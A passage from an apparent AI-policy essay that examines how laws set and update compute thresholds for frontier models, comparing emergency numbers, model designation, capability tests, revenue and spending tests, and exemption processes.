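The clause works in the first year, though the tenfold margin is smaller than it looks. A developer could start a run of just under 10^26 operations at the end of June, stay below the threshold, and finish in December, when the dangerous ability takes only 10^26. If efficiency had only doubled that year, the right threshold for December would have been 5 × 10^25, and the scheduled 3 × 10^25 would have been slightly too strict.

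The new method in July uses up the whole margin, so for two months a large company can release a model with the dangerous ability without testing it. The ordinary two-step reduction wouldn't have been enough, even without the three months' notice, because it would have lowered the threshold only to 3 × 10^23, about the amount the ability needs by December. Three steps are enough, but the Agency can use them only if it knows that a model below the threshold is dangerous, and the law doesn't require anyone to test those models. The Agency took two months to find out in this example, but in practice it could take much longer unless it has the staff and access to test some smaller models itself.

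The size test also becomes a problem, because the law would exempt small companies at any compute threshold. Many of them could pay for a run of 3 × 10^23 operations, which costs about $420,000 at the chip prices used earlier for 10^25 operations.

The worst failure comes in the third year, when the emergency number lapses at the end of February and the threshold returns to the schedule, which by then has reached 10^24. The threshold rises tenfold even though the danger has grown and nobody has decided to raise it. Drafters can fix this by keeping an emergency number in force until the Agency replaces it. A mistaken emergency number could then last for years, but for a testing duty that is less serious than letting the number lapse too soon. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders against individual models do expire unless the government makes a new finding, which is sensible because such an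 order can stop a company from using its model.

Even with that repair, the clause can't lower the threshold far enough. By the end of the third year, a model needs about 3 × 10^22 operations to reach the ability, which is below the minimum threshold of 10^23 in paragraph 4. Legislators could lower the minimum, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds* counted over 200 models above 10^23 some years ago. A threshold that low would cover nearly every general-purpose model a large company trains, so the size test would effectively decide who is regulated.

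### When another tool works better than a new number

Designating a single model is the better response when the evidence concerns only that model. Suppose testers find one dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^23 operations, and 150 harmless models used more compute than that but less than the current threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to cover the dangerous model would also cover the 150 harmless ones. The EU's power to designate individual models under Annex XIII avoids this, and other legislatures could write a similar power into their laws.

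A designation power needs safeguards because officials could use it against a company they dislike. The FRONTIER Act's procedure for emergency orders is a reasonable template. According to Lori Trahan's office, each order must state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, where the government must justify the order, and can then go to court. Designation stops working well when dangerous models become common, because officials have to make a separate case for each one.

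At that point a capability test is better. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends that laws include a way to replace the measure as well as its value. In its framework, Anthropic also accepts that a capability threshold may make sense as the compute needed for dangerous models falls. A legislature can authorise such a test in advance and let the agency decide when to start using it.

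A capability test meant to catch efficient models has to be joined to the compute threshold by "or". *Legal Considerations* compares two versions of SB 1047 that show why. The May 2024 draft put "or" before its capability test, so the test could add efficient models that fell below the threshold. The final bill had a cost test instead, and because it followed "and", it could only remove models.

Capability tests come too late for some duties. *The California Report* gives the example of rules on training data, which a developer can hardly follow if it learns only after release that they applied. Self-assessment is another weakness. A New York City law requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias but lets each employer judge whether its own tool is covered. Researchers who checked 391 employers in 2024 found published audits from only 18. An AI developer that tests its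 own model to see whether the law applies would have the same incentive to conclude that it doesn't. Using compute as a first filter, as Transformer recommends, avoids much of this if the government itself then tests every model above the threshold. The threshold can then be fairly low, and its exact value matters less.

A revenue or spending test is the right way to address complaints about burdens on small companies. Moving the threshold is often a poor way to relieve a particular group, as Arnold and Bernardo argue. If a start-up with $5 million in revenue objects to a threshold of 10^25, raising it to 10^26 also exempts much larger companies that could easily comply. *The California Report* warns against general measures of company size, such as the number of employees, because small firms such as DeepSeek can build influential models. Measures specific to AI, such as spending on AI research,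 are less open to that objection.

Drafters again have to choose between "and" and "or" when they combine revenue and spending tests. The FRONTIER Act's tier for large developers requires both revenue and spending, so a laboratory that spends $3 billion and sells nothing is exempt from that tier's duties, however capable its models are. Anthropic's framework requires either high revenue or high spending, so it would cover that laboratory.

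Revenue and cost tests also go out of date. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* suggested a revenue cutoff of around $100 million, but by June 2026 the company had moved to $500 million. An updating clause should therefore cover the dollar figures as well as the compute figure, as the FRONTIER Act's does. Otherwise an outdated dollar figure can cancel the effect of a well-chosen compute threshold, as SB 1047's fixed cost test could have done.

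When the problem is too many old models above the threshold, an exemption process is more precise than raising the threshold. Arnold and Bernardo set out the choices involved, including whether an exemption is automatic or needs evidence, who grants it and how long it lasts. A sensible version would automatically exempt a model after a year without a serious incident, unless the regulator objects, and would end the exemption if the developer trained the model further. A new model trained with the same compute would still have to be tested, whereas a higher threshold would exempt it too.
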